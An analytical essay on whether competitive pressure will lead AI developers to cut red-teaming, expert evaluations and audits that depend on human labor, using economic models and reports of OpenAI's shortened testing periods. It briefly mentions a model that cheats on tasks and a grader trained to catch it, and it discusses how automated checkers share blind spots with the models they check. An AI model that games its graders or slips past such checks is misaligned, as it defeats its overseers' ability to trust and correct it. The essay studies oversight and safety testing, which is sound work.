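# Competitive pressure on AI safety methods that depend on expert human labor

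## What the argument claims and what it assumes

Companies that build large AI models rely partly on skilled people to learn whether their models are safe. Specialists attack a model by hand to find its failures, judge whether its answers would help someone make a weapon, and inspect the developer's safety practices. Their time does not get cheaper as computing does. According to a common argument in AI safety, competing companies will therefore cut back this work as they release models faster and more people use them.

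The difference in cost is clear even for a small task like writing a preference label, a record of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers collect these labels in bulk to train models toward the behavior people want, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated that a label cost $0.67 from a person and $0.06 from a model at 2023 prices. They calculated the human price by multiplying the 304 words an annotator had to read by Google Cloud's rate of about $0.11 per 50 words. They based the model price on OpenAI's charges for two GPT-4 passes over each pair of answers, with the order reversed the second time because models tend to favor an answer for its position. They left out the cost of training annotators and of hiring experts instead of crowd workers, which would widen the gap, and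 the cost of setting up the model, which would narrow it.

Those prices are out of date. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the 2026 price of a human label at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and the price of a model's label at less than a cent. A human label used to cost about eleven times as much as a model's, and now costs at least a hundred times as much.

The cheap AI labels were not visibly worse, either. Human judges preferred summaries from a model trained on AI labels to those of a baseline model 71% of the time, against 73% for a model trained on human labels, and the difference was not statistically significant. On harmlessness, the model trained on AI labels did better, with 88% of its answers rated harmless, against 76% for the one trained on human labels. But Lee and colleagues needed human raters to make these comparisons, and three of them assessed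 each of about 2,000 sets of answers. Lambert also reports that leading companies still treat human preference data as an advantage over their rivals. In that case, competition gives a company a reason to buy more human work, the opposite of what the argument predicts.

### From the bitter lesson to safety

The background to the argument is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, Sutton observed that researchers kept building their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. This helped at first but then stopped helping, and general methods that used far more computation overtook it. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go some 20 years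 later, and speech recognition and computer vision followed a similar pattern. Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as if computing power were fixed, when its unit cost is actually falling exponentially and far more of it becomes available in a little more time than a typical project lasts.

Sutton wrote about making machines capable and did not discuss safety. Other researchers have since inferred that if computation keeps getting cheaper, a good solution to AI safety should turn more computation into more safety. One candidate is debate, in which two AI assistants argue against each other before a judge. The hope is that a longer and deeper debate gives the judge better grounds for trusting the answer. Extending the debate takes more computation but little human time. In an April 2025 talk, *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, Brown presented a similar view on behalf of his fellow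 researcher Stephen McAleer, who holds that alignment techniques must improve with scale, as models do.

Safety work differs from chess in two ways that weaken the analogy. A chess program wins or loses, so anyone could see which method was better, but safety teams often have no such score. Brown pointed out that McAleer's own proposal has this problem, because it trains a grader to catch a model that cheats, and the training works only where somebody already knows whether the model cheated. The experts' work is also different. CeSIA, a French AI safety center, explains in its textbook that the bitter lesson is a warning against building domain knowledge into a system, not against human engineering in general. A specialist who spends a week attacking a finished model does not build domain knowledge into it. Sutton's history therefore gives a reason to expect automated checks to improve, but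 it cannot show that human checks are useless.

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) read the lesson differently. It compared safety benchmarks across dozens of open models and found that scores on about half of the benchmarks rose closely with general capability. It concluded that researchers should work on the safety problems that bigger models will not solve by themselves. This version is more favorable to expert labor because it identifies problems where scarce expert hours would still be useful.

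### The work in question

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before others do. In manual red-teaming, a person writes prompts, reads the answers and tries again. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes it as structured testing, usually in a controlled setting and with the developer's help, and notes that the field has not agreed on what red-teaming covers or how to judge its results.

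In an expert evaluation, a specialist such as a biologist judges how dangerous a model's abilities are. Reading alarming answers is not enough for this. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) reports that red-team exercises usually end as soon as harmful content appears and rarely establish what the same person could have done with a web search. An uplift trial tests what the model adds by comparing how well people do a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with and without the model. An alignment audit searches a trained model for hidden or harmful tendencies. "Audit" can also mean an outside check of the developer's safety practices. An external evaluator is any outside person or body that does such checks or tests the model itself. Developers usually publish the findings in a system card, a report that accompanies a model and covers its abilities, tests and safeguards.

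All this work can be labor-bound, meaning that its output depends mainly on hours of skilled human work and cheaper computation does little to lower its cost. In an automatable method, models do most of the work, so output grows as computation becomes cheaper or more plentiful. An activity can move from one category to the other, as red-teaming has partly done.

### The premises

Written out, the argument runs:

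1. An hour of expert work does not get cheaper when computation does.
2. Developers release models more often and each model has more uses, so the demand for safety work grows.
3. Rivals punish delay. A developer that waits for people to finish their checks loses customers or its place at the front.
4. Developers will therefore drop labor-bound safety work or thin it.

Each line above the last is an empirical claim that evidence could show to be false for a given company or method. The last line is a prediction that depends on further assumptions, which are usually unstated.

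Lambert describes the cost of human labor as roughly constant while models get better and cheaper, but the total cost also depends on how many hours the work takes. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports that its system cuts a red-teaming exercise from weeks to about three hours. Operators had been spending more time connecting attack tools to one another than probing the target. If that is typical, a good part of the "expert" labor never needed an expert, and automating it loses little judgment.

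The simplest evidence of demand for safety work is the pace of model releases. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 publicly available on July 9, 2026, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), which also covers new models from SpaceXAI and Meta. By November 19, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2, which *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists alongside new models from Anthropic and Google. The two OpenAI generations were therefore at most 19 weeks apart. New uses of AI also create more safety work. *Agentic Web* (2025) considers AI agents that buy tickets or manage payments across many websites, and concludes that manual red-teaming cannot keep up with the continual testing such agents need.

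Of the argument's claims, the claim that companies lose out to rivals when they delay is backed by the most statements but the least measurement. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a company that holds a model back for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. OpenAI's Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". When Anthropic endorsed California's transparency bill SB 53 in September 2025, it wrote that without such a law developers could face growing incentives to dial back their safety programs to compete. Experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, made similar comments, and one expected firms to release models even when they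 knew that outsized harm was probable. These are informed opinions, but some come from companies with an interest in the outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, and that anyone who believes it has done so must show it in the particular setting.

There are at least two reasons to insist on that. First, governments can interrupt the race. Hiscott and colleagues recount that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess its capabilities. Second, delay is expensive even for a company without rivals. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, wrote in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* in the winter of 2022–23 that each day of waiting costs a company the revenue from customers who would already pay for the model. So when a company shortens its testing,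 that alone does not prove that competition was the cause.

The prediction assumes that the market does not reward the work, but sometimes it does. The safety tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of a safe system compared with an equally capable unsafe one. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry stresses that this includes developers' time and computation as well as money. The tax can be negative. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, to untuned models of similar size because it was easier to use, and human work of that kind pays for itself. The argument is strongest for work such as a search for hidden tendencies that finds nothing, because the customer is left with exactly the same product.

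### Money, use and calendar time

The argument often treats "cost" as one quantity. It helps to separate what a developer pays once per model from what grows with use. Suppose that people spend F hours checking a model before release and r hours of review for each use afterward. Over n uses the total is

$$H = F + r\,n, \qquad \frac{H}{n} = \frac{F}{n} + r .$$

As n grows, the one-time work is spread over more uses, so it takes fewer hours per use, while the hours of review per use stay the same. In an invented example, an audit takes 5,000 hours whether the model goes on to hold one billion conversations or ten billion. If staff read one conversation in 10,000 for five minutes each, review takes about 8,300 hours for one billion conversations and about 83,000 for ten billion. Growth in use therefore greatly increases the work of human monitoring but barely affects a check before release,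 where the work grows with the number of releases because each new model needs its own F.

F may not be much of a financial burden. Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT cost, in total, between 5 and 20% of what GPT-3 had cost, and that most of this did not depend on the model's size. He added that a more expensive model can justify a larger alignment team. If training budgets grow faster than the cost of expert checks, the checks become a smaller share of the total.

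Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguished performance and cost from date-competitiveness, the ability to have a system ready no later than one's rivals. In his most extreme scenario, where AI progress suddenly becomes very fast, a project whose system is twice as capable and half the price still loses if it arrives 100 days late. Delays matter less in ordinary markets, but the distinction still applies. Six weeks of work by 20 specialists costs little for a company with billions in revenue, but six weeks is nearly a third of the 19 weeks between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2. A developer can sometimes save time by spending more, for example by hiring more red-teamers to work in parallel, but this does little to shorten an experiment whose participants need weeks to learn a laboratory technique.

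Alignment work does get faster with practice. Leike recalled that aligning a raw model took about nine months for GPT-3 and about three months once the team could reuse its code and data. But he expected this speedup to end because more capable models would need new techniques.

### Four outcomes and two conclusions

Whether the prediction comes true depends on whether companies drop the human work, thin it, replace it with work done by models, or keep it in full. Thinning means continuing the work with less time or fewer people, and it includes having a team of the same size cover twice as many releases. Only dropping and thinning fit the prediction directly. Replacement may be a loss or an improvement, depending on whether the models find what the people found. Work that a company keeps in full counts against the argument, unless a law required the company to keep it.

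People who accept the premises recommend different things. Some favor automatable methods, so that safety work grows with the computation that drives the rest of AI development. Hoogland and colleagues founded the nonprofit Resolution in 2026 partly for this reason and are investing heavily in automating alignment research, although they also plan to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

This recommendation assumes that the models do the same job as the people. Gaikwad (2026) disputes this in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*. Studies in which automated red-teaming beats human red-teaming measure how thoroughly each side searches a list of harms the developer drew up in advance, and no attacker working from that list will find a harm missing from it. Gaikwad found such harms, which English benchmarks miss, by prompting a current open model in other languages. A February 2026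 Econlib essay reaches a related conclusion from economics. Scaling raises a model's average performance but leaves surprising errors, so businesses that adopt AI still have to pay for human oversight and testing, and labor remains a complement to computation.

The other recommendation is to require the human work by law. If every developer must do it, none loses ground to the others by doing it. Leike's version of the premise already allows for this, since he wrote that companies in a highly competitive market cannot afford large alignment taxes "if there is no enforcement of universal alignment standards". Policy has moved quickly in this direction. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. It also describes three bills in Congress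 that would set up a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California's new proposals include independent monitors for AI labs. However, rivals in other countries may not face the same requirements, and a duty to hire an auditor does not fix how many hours the auditor's staff will spend or how much of the work they will hand to a model.

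A law could let a developer run automated attacks at whatever scale it can afford, while also requiring it to let outside experts decide which harms those attacks look for. The expensive human hours would then go where Gaikwad finds that automated testing misses harms.

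## Economic models of safety spending when compute gets cheaper

The argument depends on compute getting cheaper while an hour of expert work does not. Economists have studied price gaps of this kind since the 1960s, and some have recently modeled how AI developers would respond. In these models, cheaper compute can lead to less safety or more, depending on how well safety work uses compute, who pays when a system fails, and how much a developer loses by waiting.

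### Baumol's cost disease

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, sought to explain why services such as teaching and live music keep getting more expensive even when they are well run. He divided the economy into a progressive sector, where machines and new techniques steadily raise output per hour of labor, and a stagnant sector, where output per hour stays the same. For example, a half-hour performance by a horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labor, and the audience would not welcome a reduction.

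If $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the amounts of labor in the stagnant and the progressive sector, $a$ and $b$ are constants, and productivity in the progressive sector grows at a rate $g$ over time $t$, the two outputs are

$$Y_1 = aL_1, \qquad Y_2 = bL_2e^{gt}.$$

Workers can change jobs, so wages in the two sectors rise together. Baumol let them rise as fast as productivity in the progressive sector, from a starting level $W$ to $We^{gt}$. Dividing each sector's wage bill by its output gives the cost of one unit:

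$$C_1 = \frac{We^{gt}}{a}, \qquad C_2 = \frac{W}{b}.$$

The cost of the progressive sector's product stays constant, while the stagnant sector's product gets more expensive without limit. If wages and the progressive sector's productivity both grow by 2% a year, a concert costs 2% more every year even though the concert is the same. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

It suggests that the argument's premise, that an expert hour won't become cheaper, is if anything too weak. A biologist who can judge a model's answers could also take a job in which AI makes biologists more productive, and a developer has to match that job's pay. An expert hour would then become more expensive.

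Baumol also worked out how much of the stagnant service people would keep buying. If buyers always split their spending between the two sectors in the same proportion and the total workforce is constant, each sector keeps the same number of workers. The quintets play as many concerts as before, but their share of total output shrinks toward zero. The equivalent at an AI company is a red team that stays the same size while the number of models and uses keeps growing, so each one gets less red-teaming.

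Keeping the same amount of review per unit of output gets very expensive as other work becomes more productive. If a company has one reviewer for every 100 other workers, and only the others become 100 times as productive, it needs one reviewer for each of them. Baumol expected a service to survive such costs if its buyers would not do without it, as with higher education, or if the public paid. A law that requires expert review has a similar effect, because developers have to buy it. Baumol expected other services to shrink to a small luxury trade or pass to amateurs, with some loss of quality.

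The comparison with music is weaker when buyers care only about the result. In Baumol's stagnant services, the labor is the end product. For most manufactured goods it is only a means, and the buyer of an air conditioner does not care how many hours went into it. A developer that wants to know whether its model could help someone make a weapon is closer to that buyer, because it would take the answer from a machine if it could trust the answer. Expert testing therefore has the cost disease only as long as no machine can do the job equally well. Baumol allowed for such changes, noting that the mass media had produced close substitutes for live performance with spectacular gains in productivity. The quintet is a better comparison where human involvement is part of what people want, for example when the public wants someone outside the company to vouch for its safety.

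### A race in which developers buy only compute

There is no race in Baumol's economy. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modeled companies that compete to develop a new and possibly dangerous AI system. Each company buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. The compute it spends on performance is $X_p$ and the compute it spends on safety is $X_s$. They yield

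$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta}.$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $p$ is the system's performance. A company's chance of winning the race is its share of the total performance of all competitors.
- $s$ is the odds that the company does not cause a disaster. The probability is $s/(1+s)$, so odds of 9 mean a 90% chance of no disaster.
- $A$ and $B$ are constants for how productive the company is at safety and at performance.
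- $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the rates at which safety and performance respond to compute. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, four times as much safety compute doubles the odds.
- $\theta$ is the rate at which safety falls as performance rises.

Jensen and colleagues use $\theta$ to measure the safety tax. If $\theta$ is 0.5, doubling a system's performance lowers the odds of no disaster by about 29% unless the company spends more on safety. If $\theta$ is zero or negative, there is little or no tax. Their example is self-driving cars, which few people will buy unless they are safe as well as capable. The cost of $X_s$ is separate from the safety tax. The model includes no delay because all the companies choose once, at the same time.

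Substituting the equation for performance into the equation for safety gives

$$s = \frac{A}{B^{\theta}}\, X_s^{\alpha} X_p^{-\theta\beta}.$$

Now let compute become so cheap that a company buys $c$ times as much of it for both purposes. The safety compute contributes a factor of $c^{\alpha}$ and the performance compute a factor of $c^{-\theta\beta}$, so

$$s(cX_s, cX_p) = c^{\,\alpha-\theta\beta}\, s(X_s, X_p).$$

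Extra compute improves safety if $\alpha$ is greater than $\theta\beta$ and reduces it if $\alpha$ is smaller.

If $\beta$ and $\theta$ are both 0.5 and the company uses 100 times as much compute, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 raises the odds of no disaster by a factor of $100^{0.25}$, or about 3.2. An $\alpha$ of 0.1 multiplies the odds by $100^{-0.15}$, which halves them. A company that began with a 90% chance of causing no disaster would end up at about 97% with the higher $\alpha$ and 82% with the lower one.

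The company could respond by moving compute from performance to safety, but this hardly helps when $\alpha$ is low. If performance compute grows by a factor of $c$, safety compute has to grow by a factor of $c^{\theta\beta/\alpha}$ to keep the odds unchanged. In the example, that factor is 10 when $\alpha$ is 0.5 and 100,000 when $\alpha$ is 0.1.

These figures don't show how companies would actually divide their compute. Claim 1 of the paper addresses that choice for two identical competitors and holds that a higher price of compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if $\theta > \alpha/\beta$. This is the same condition as before, $\alpha < \theta\beta$. When $\alpha$ is below this threshold, cheaper compute makes the race more dangerous, because both companies buy more of it and performance grows faster than safety. With $\beta$ and $\theta$ at 0.5, the threshold is an $\alpha$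 of 0.25.

Competition matters in this model because a company's chance of winning depends only on its performance relative to its rival's. If both companies double their performance, each still has an even chance of winning, but if $\theta$ is positive, both systems become more dangerous. If only one company holds back, its rival becomes more likely to win. Jensen and colleagues found that the pressure disappears if one company gets compute so cheaply that the other cannot keep up, since it can then win the race and still spend heavily on safety. A small discount for one company can instead lower safety.

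Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model by hand, so they tested these claims numerically instead of proving them. They had a program adjust each company's choice to the other's until neither changed, and checked each claim at many combinations of parameter values. They describe the results as robust observations about the model.

A bigger limitation for the argument about expert labor is that the model omits labor. Jensen and colleagues left it out partly for simplicity and partly because companies can respond more easily to a change in the price of compute than to a change in researchers' wages. A low $\alpha$ can approximate labor-bound work, since extra compute helps little in both cases, but it doesn't capture the obvious remedy of hiring more people.

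Suppose that safety also depends on expert hours $H$, so that $s = A X_s^{\alpha} H^{\eta} p^{-\theta}$, where $\eta$ measures how strongly safety responds to those hours. If both kinds of compute grow by a factor of $c$, the company can keep its odds constant by increasing expert hours by a factor of $c^{(\theta\beta-\alpha)/\eta}$. With an $\alpha$ of 0.1, an assumed $\eta$ of 0.5 and the other values as before, 100 times the compute requires about four times the expert hours. That would take a lot of hiring, but the increase is far smaller than a 100,000-fold increase in safety compute. If $\eta$ were 0.1, however, the company would need 1,000 times the hours. Whether labor-bound safety work can keep up therefore depends on how much each additional expert finds, which people making the verbal argument rarely discuss.

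There is also little evidence on $\alpha$. Jensen and colleagues cite work in which results on some safety benchmarks improved as a power law of compute, but say that this has been studied far less than performance. The mixed benchmark results of adamk, Ren and colleagues suggest that $\alpha$ differs from one safety problem to another. If so, cheaper compute could make models safer in some respects and more dangerous in others.

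### When people have to check the output

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, do include human time, and treat it as the main thing that limits what an economy can safely do with AI. For every task they compare two costs. The cost to automate is what it takes to have an AI agent do the task, and it falls as compute and knowledge accumulate. The cost to verify is what it takes for a person to establish that the agent did the task properly. They write it as

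$$c_H = \frac{w\,t}{S},$$

where $w$ is the expert's wage, $t$ is the time it takes for the truth about a result to come out, and $S$ is the expert's experience. A programming error may show up within milliseconds, but a bad venture-capital investment may take years. An experienced person can often see the problem sooner, so a higher $S$ lowers the cost.

Catalini and colleagues multiply a wage by the whole waiting time, which is unusual. They justify this by saying that whoever approves a result remains responsible for it until the truth is known. This makes sense for an insurer or an auditor who signs a report, but it fits pre-release testing less well, because a developer normally pays its testers for weeks of work and not for years of liability.

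The term "verification cost disease" has been used for a problem that resembles Baumol's cost disease. Experience makes an expert faster, but it also raises the expert's wage, and the wage may rise more than the speed. Suppose speed is proportional to experience, and wages grow with experience to the power of 1.5. An expert with twice the experience then takes half as long and earns 2.8 times as much per hour, so the check costs 1.4 times as much. A company could avoid this by hiring someone less experienced, so the problem matters mainly for checks that only the best experts can do. Baumol's version doesn't depend on this condition, because the same expert doing the same work gets more expensive each year.

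Tasks fall into four zones, depending on the cost of automating them and the cost of verifying them. A task is cheap to automate if an agent can do it for less than a person's wage, and affordable to verify if the check fits within the verification budget.

| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
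| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

As compute gets cheaper, some tasks become cheap for agents to do but remain too expensive to check. These tasks enter the Runaway Risk Zone. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to deploy agents there anyway, because the companies get the savings while other people bear much of the risk.

They also expect the supply of experts to decline, because people become experts partly by doing routine work, and fewer juniors will learn the trade when agents take over that work. Meanwhile, every correction an expert makes can become training data for a system that later does the same job. This second process is not obviously bad for safety testing, since records of human red-teaming can help train automated attackers and so make it possible to automate a method that depended on human labor. But if the field then stops training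 people, it may have nobody left to notice when the automated attackers miss something.

The paper predicts that companies will keep hiring experts where failure is expensive, as in health care, finance and defense, and will check samples because they cannot check everything. In its model, a company's verification budget rises with the share of the damage it has to pay for. The budget also rises with the scale of deployment, because more agents in use mean more potential liability. Growth therefore gives a developer that has to pay for its failures a reason to check more, contrary to the argument that growing use will displace human checks. If the developer pays for none of the damage, the budget falls to the minimum however large the company becomes.

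Models could do the checking instead of human experts, and their cost also falls with compute, but Catalini and colleagues warn that this gives false confidence if the checker and the model it checks share blind spots. If 50 of 1,000 answers contain a hidden flaw, a checker whose mistakes are unrelated to the first model's might miss 10% of the flaws and let 5 through, while a checker with the same blind spots might miss 80% and let 40 through. The second checker would flag only 10 answers instead of 45, so the less reliable check would make the first model look safer.

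How serious this is depends on how similar the two models are, which the paper does not settle. Catalini and colleagues represent shared blind spots with a penalty that they assume is much greater than one, so the danger is an assumption of their model rather than a finding. The warning also applies more to automated audits that find nothing than to automated attacks that succeed. A person can confirm that an attack worked by reading the dangerous instructions it got a model to produce, but confirming that there was nothing for an audit to find may take as much expert work as the audit replaced.

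### When competition raises safety spending

Jensen and colleagues assume that performance alone decides who wins. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studied a market in which safety also helps firms compete. One provider supplies an AI model to several rival firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the model gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency loses some reputation or pays a fine. The provider decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each firm over the provider's fee. Each firm then decides how much safety training to add, and finally how much to sell.

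Tsoy measures investment by the amount of safety training data. When the provider has not already done enough, each firm raises the total to

$$k = \left(\frac{h\,b\,v}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+h)}.$$

Here $b$ is the cost of accidents that more data could prevent, $h$ is the rate at which accidents become rarer as data grows, $v$ is how strongly the firm's profit depends on its costs, and $\lambda$ is the price of one piece of data.

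Competition enters the model through $v$. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. The industry gains nothing when customers switch between firms, so firms that coordinated to maximize their joint profit would spend less on safety than firms that compete. With five firms, an $h$ of 1 and moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), his formulas imply that each firm aims for about 53% more safety data than would maximize the industry's joint profit.

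The same formulas imply that each firm aims for about 17% less safety when there are five firms than when there are two, because its profits are lower and it has less to gain from an improvement. Competing firms do spend more than a coordinated industry would, but that comparison holds the size of the industry fixed. The provider invests more as the number of firms grows, since one improvement to its model then benefits more customers. But it may still invest too little because it receives only part of the benefit through its fees.

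Tsoy's assumptions exclude much of what worries people about a race between developers. The main model has only one provider, so the competing companies are its customers, not developers of frontier models. These firms bear the cost of their own accidents, and access to the AI model does not allow one firm to drive the others out. The accidents are small and become rarer as training data grows, and Tsoy says the analysis does not cover catastrophic risks. He argues in an appendix that several providers would change fees but not investment, but only if customers find it hard to switch, and this extension does not include a race to release a better model. His result is a good reason to expect competing businesses to spend money to prevent embarrassing chatbot errors, but it gives much less reason to expect a search for rare and disastrous abilities, which would mostly harm people who are neither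 customers nor shareholders.

The formula also shows why spending is a poor measure of safety. Suppose that a model can produce safety data as useful as human data at a hundredth of the price, which is roughly the current gap for preference labels. With an $h$ of 1, a firm would use ten times as much data and spend a tenth as much money. Someone who looked only at the budget would conclude that the firm had neglected safety. They could not tell this case from one in which the cheaper data missed the important failures and left the firm with a worse product.

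### Wages and delay

In all these models, a developer spends money, labor or compute on safety. None of them includes the revenue it loses while a finished AI model is held back for safety testing. A rough calculation suggests this lost revenue is often by far the larger cost.

Suppose that 30 experts each spend 160 hours testing a model before its release and that an hour of their time costs $400. The bill is

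$$30 \times 160 \times \$400 = \$1.92\text{ million}.$$

At eight hours a day, 160 hours is 20 business days, a period that the EU's Code of Practice uses as a standard for testing time. It takes about 28 calendar days. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). If a new model would add 5% to that revenue and the tests delay it by 28 of the quarter's 92 days, the company forgoes

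$$\$17\text{ billion} \times 0.05 \times \frac{28}{92} \approx \$259\text{ million}.$$

On these assumptions, the delay costs about 135 times as much as the experts, and five hours of delay costs as much as the whole team does for the month.

The 5% is a guess, but the delay costs more than the experts unless the new model adds less than 0.04% to revenue. Forgone revenue also overstates the loss, because some of the sales might only be postponed and running the model would have cost money. If half of the forgone revenue would have gone on running the model, the delay still costs 67 times as much as the experts.

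The gap also widens as a company grows. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year, so the first two quarters together brought in about $16.2 billion. At the average revenue rate of those two quarters, the same 28-day delay would have cost about $125 million. The cost of the delay therefore roughly doubled within months, and experts' wages surely did not double in that time.

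A developer in a hurry has little reason to save on experts' pay but a strong reason to finish sooner. If 60 people can do in two weeks what 30 do in four, the wage bill stays the same and the company gains about $129 million in revenue. Competitive pressure could therefore shorten testing periods without reducing the number of testers, and might even increase it. Work that extra staff cannot speed up, such as a laboratory trial, would suffer most.

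It also means that automated testing can be attractive for its speed even when it is expensive. A company would benefit from spending $50 million on compute if that cut testing from four weeks to a few days. If human tests can run while the developer is doing other work to prepare the model for release, they cause no delay and cost only $1.92 million in total. Human review after release does not delay a launch either. In the earlier example of ten billion conversations, reviewers worked about 83,000 hours, which would cost about $33 million even at $400 an hour, far less than the cost of the delay.

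A developer would lose most of the $259 million even without rivals, which is consistent with Leike's point about the cost of waiting. The calculation leaves out the additional loss from customers who switch to another company's model and don't return. Requiring every developer to wait 28 days would prevent much of that additional loss, but each would still forgo revenue from its own delayed model.

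## OpenAI's testing periods, from GPT-4 to the present

If delay costs a developer far more than experts' wages do, competitive pressure should shorten tests before it reduces the number of testers. People who tested OpenAI's models have told journalists how much time they had, which offers a way to check this prediction. Their accounts go back to GPT-4, released in March 2023.

### From six months to a few days

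Most of the evidence comes from a Financial Times report of April 11, 2025, for which the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had up to six months for GPT-4. Staff and outside groups had only days, sometimes less than a week, to test o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

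GPT-4o came out between the two, in May 2024. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* cites an earlier report that the safety team had little time to test the model, and that OpenAI sent launch party invitations before the team had run its tests. "We basically failed at the process," one source said.

The people who spoke to the Financial Times said the newer tests were less thorough and had less time and fewer resources. Their most specific complaint was about fine-tuning, in which testers train a model further on specialized material, such as biology data, to see how much a determined user could get out of it. These tests require custom datasets and outside experts. OpenAI had committed to them but had run them only on older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI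 development*. OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini included a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for any newer model. A former technical employee also criticized OpenAI for testing checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model still changing.

OpenAI replied that it had automated some of its tests, so it needed less time. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and no common standard required fine-tuning tests.

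One detail about GPT-4 makes the lost time look serious. A person familiar with the testing said that some of the model's dangerous abilities came to light only two months in. Suppose that a team has the same chance each day of finding a particular danger and needs 60 days on average. Its chance of finding the danger within $t$ days is

$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-t/60},$$

which is 95% for 180 days and 8% for five. To reach 95% in five days, the team would have to search 36 times as fast. OpenAI could hardly hire 36 times as many specialists, but it could run 36 times as many automated attacks. Its reply is therefore plausible for dangers that automated attacks can find. It doesn't help with a danger that someone notices only after weeks of getting to know the model.

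The two periods are also hard to compare. Six months is the longest anyone had to test GPT-4, while "days" is what some testers had with o3. If OpenAI was also testing earlier checkpoints, some of the work on o3 probably began before those testers started. Neither figure measures the hours people worked, and all eight sources described the situation from their own part of the process. They agree that testing periods got shorter, but comparing six months with a few days probably exaggerates the change.

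### What OpenAI's own policy allows

Within a week of the report, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding which AI abilities are dangerous enough to require safeguards. The new version describes two kinds of test. Scalable evaluations are automated, and OpenAI presented them as a way to keep up with more frequent releases. "Deep dives" check whether the automated results are right, and can include red-teaming by experts, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organizations. The policy therefore still includes methods that depend on expert labor, mostly to check the automated ones, but it sets no minimum testing time for either.

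Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI had also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Dropping a category saves testers time even if their tools have not improved.

Another clause allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

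This is unusually direct evidence that a rival's behavior can affect a company's safety policy. But the clause covers safeguards, such as blocking dangerous requests, not how long people test a model. OpenAI also published it after the testers had described their few days with o3, so it can't explain that schedule.

### Rivalry and the other explanations

The Financial Times' sources said that OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. One of them, quoted by Windows Central, said that there was more demand for the technology, so "they want it out faster". That is a slightly different reason, because strong demand would make even a company without rivals hurry. People who work on a launch know the deadline, but they may not know why management chose it.

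OpenAI attributed its shorter testing periods to better tools. Tests shortened only by better tools should cover at least as much as the longer ones did, so the missing fine-tuning results are a problem for this explanation. The company could answer that fine-tuning was no longer worth the effort, but it told reporters only that nobody required it.

A third possibility is that each new model differed less from the one before. OpenAI had made this case a few weeks earlier in a post about its approach to safety, where it said that AI progress is continuous and that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*). On this view, months of public use partly replace months of testing. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the post inclined the company to release models unless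 there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

Smaller steps between models don't explain o3's short testing period well, because the testers were worried about how capable the new models were becoming. One said that testing had been more thorough when the technology was less important. Smaller steps would justify short tests for minor upgrades, but major advances would still call for longer ones.

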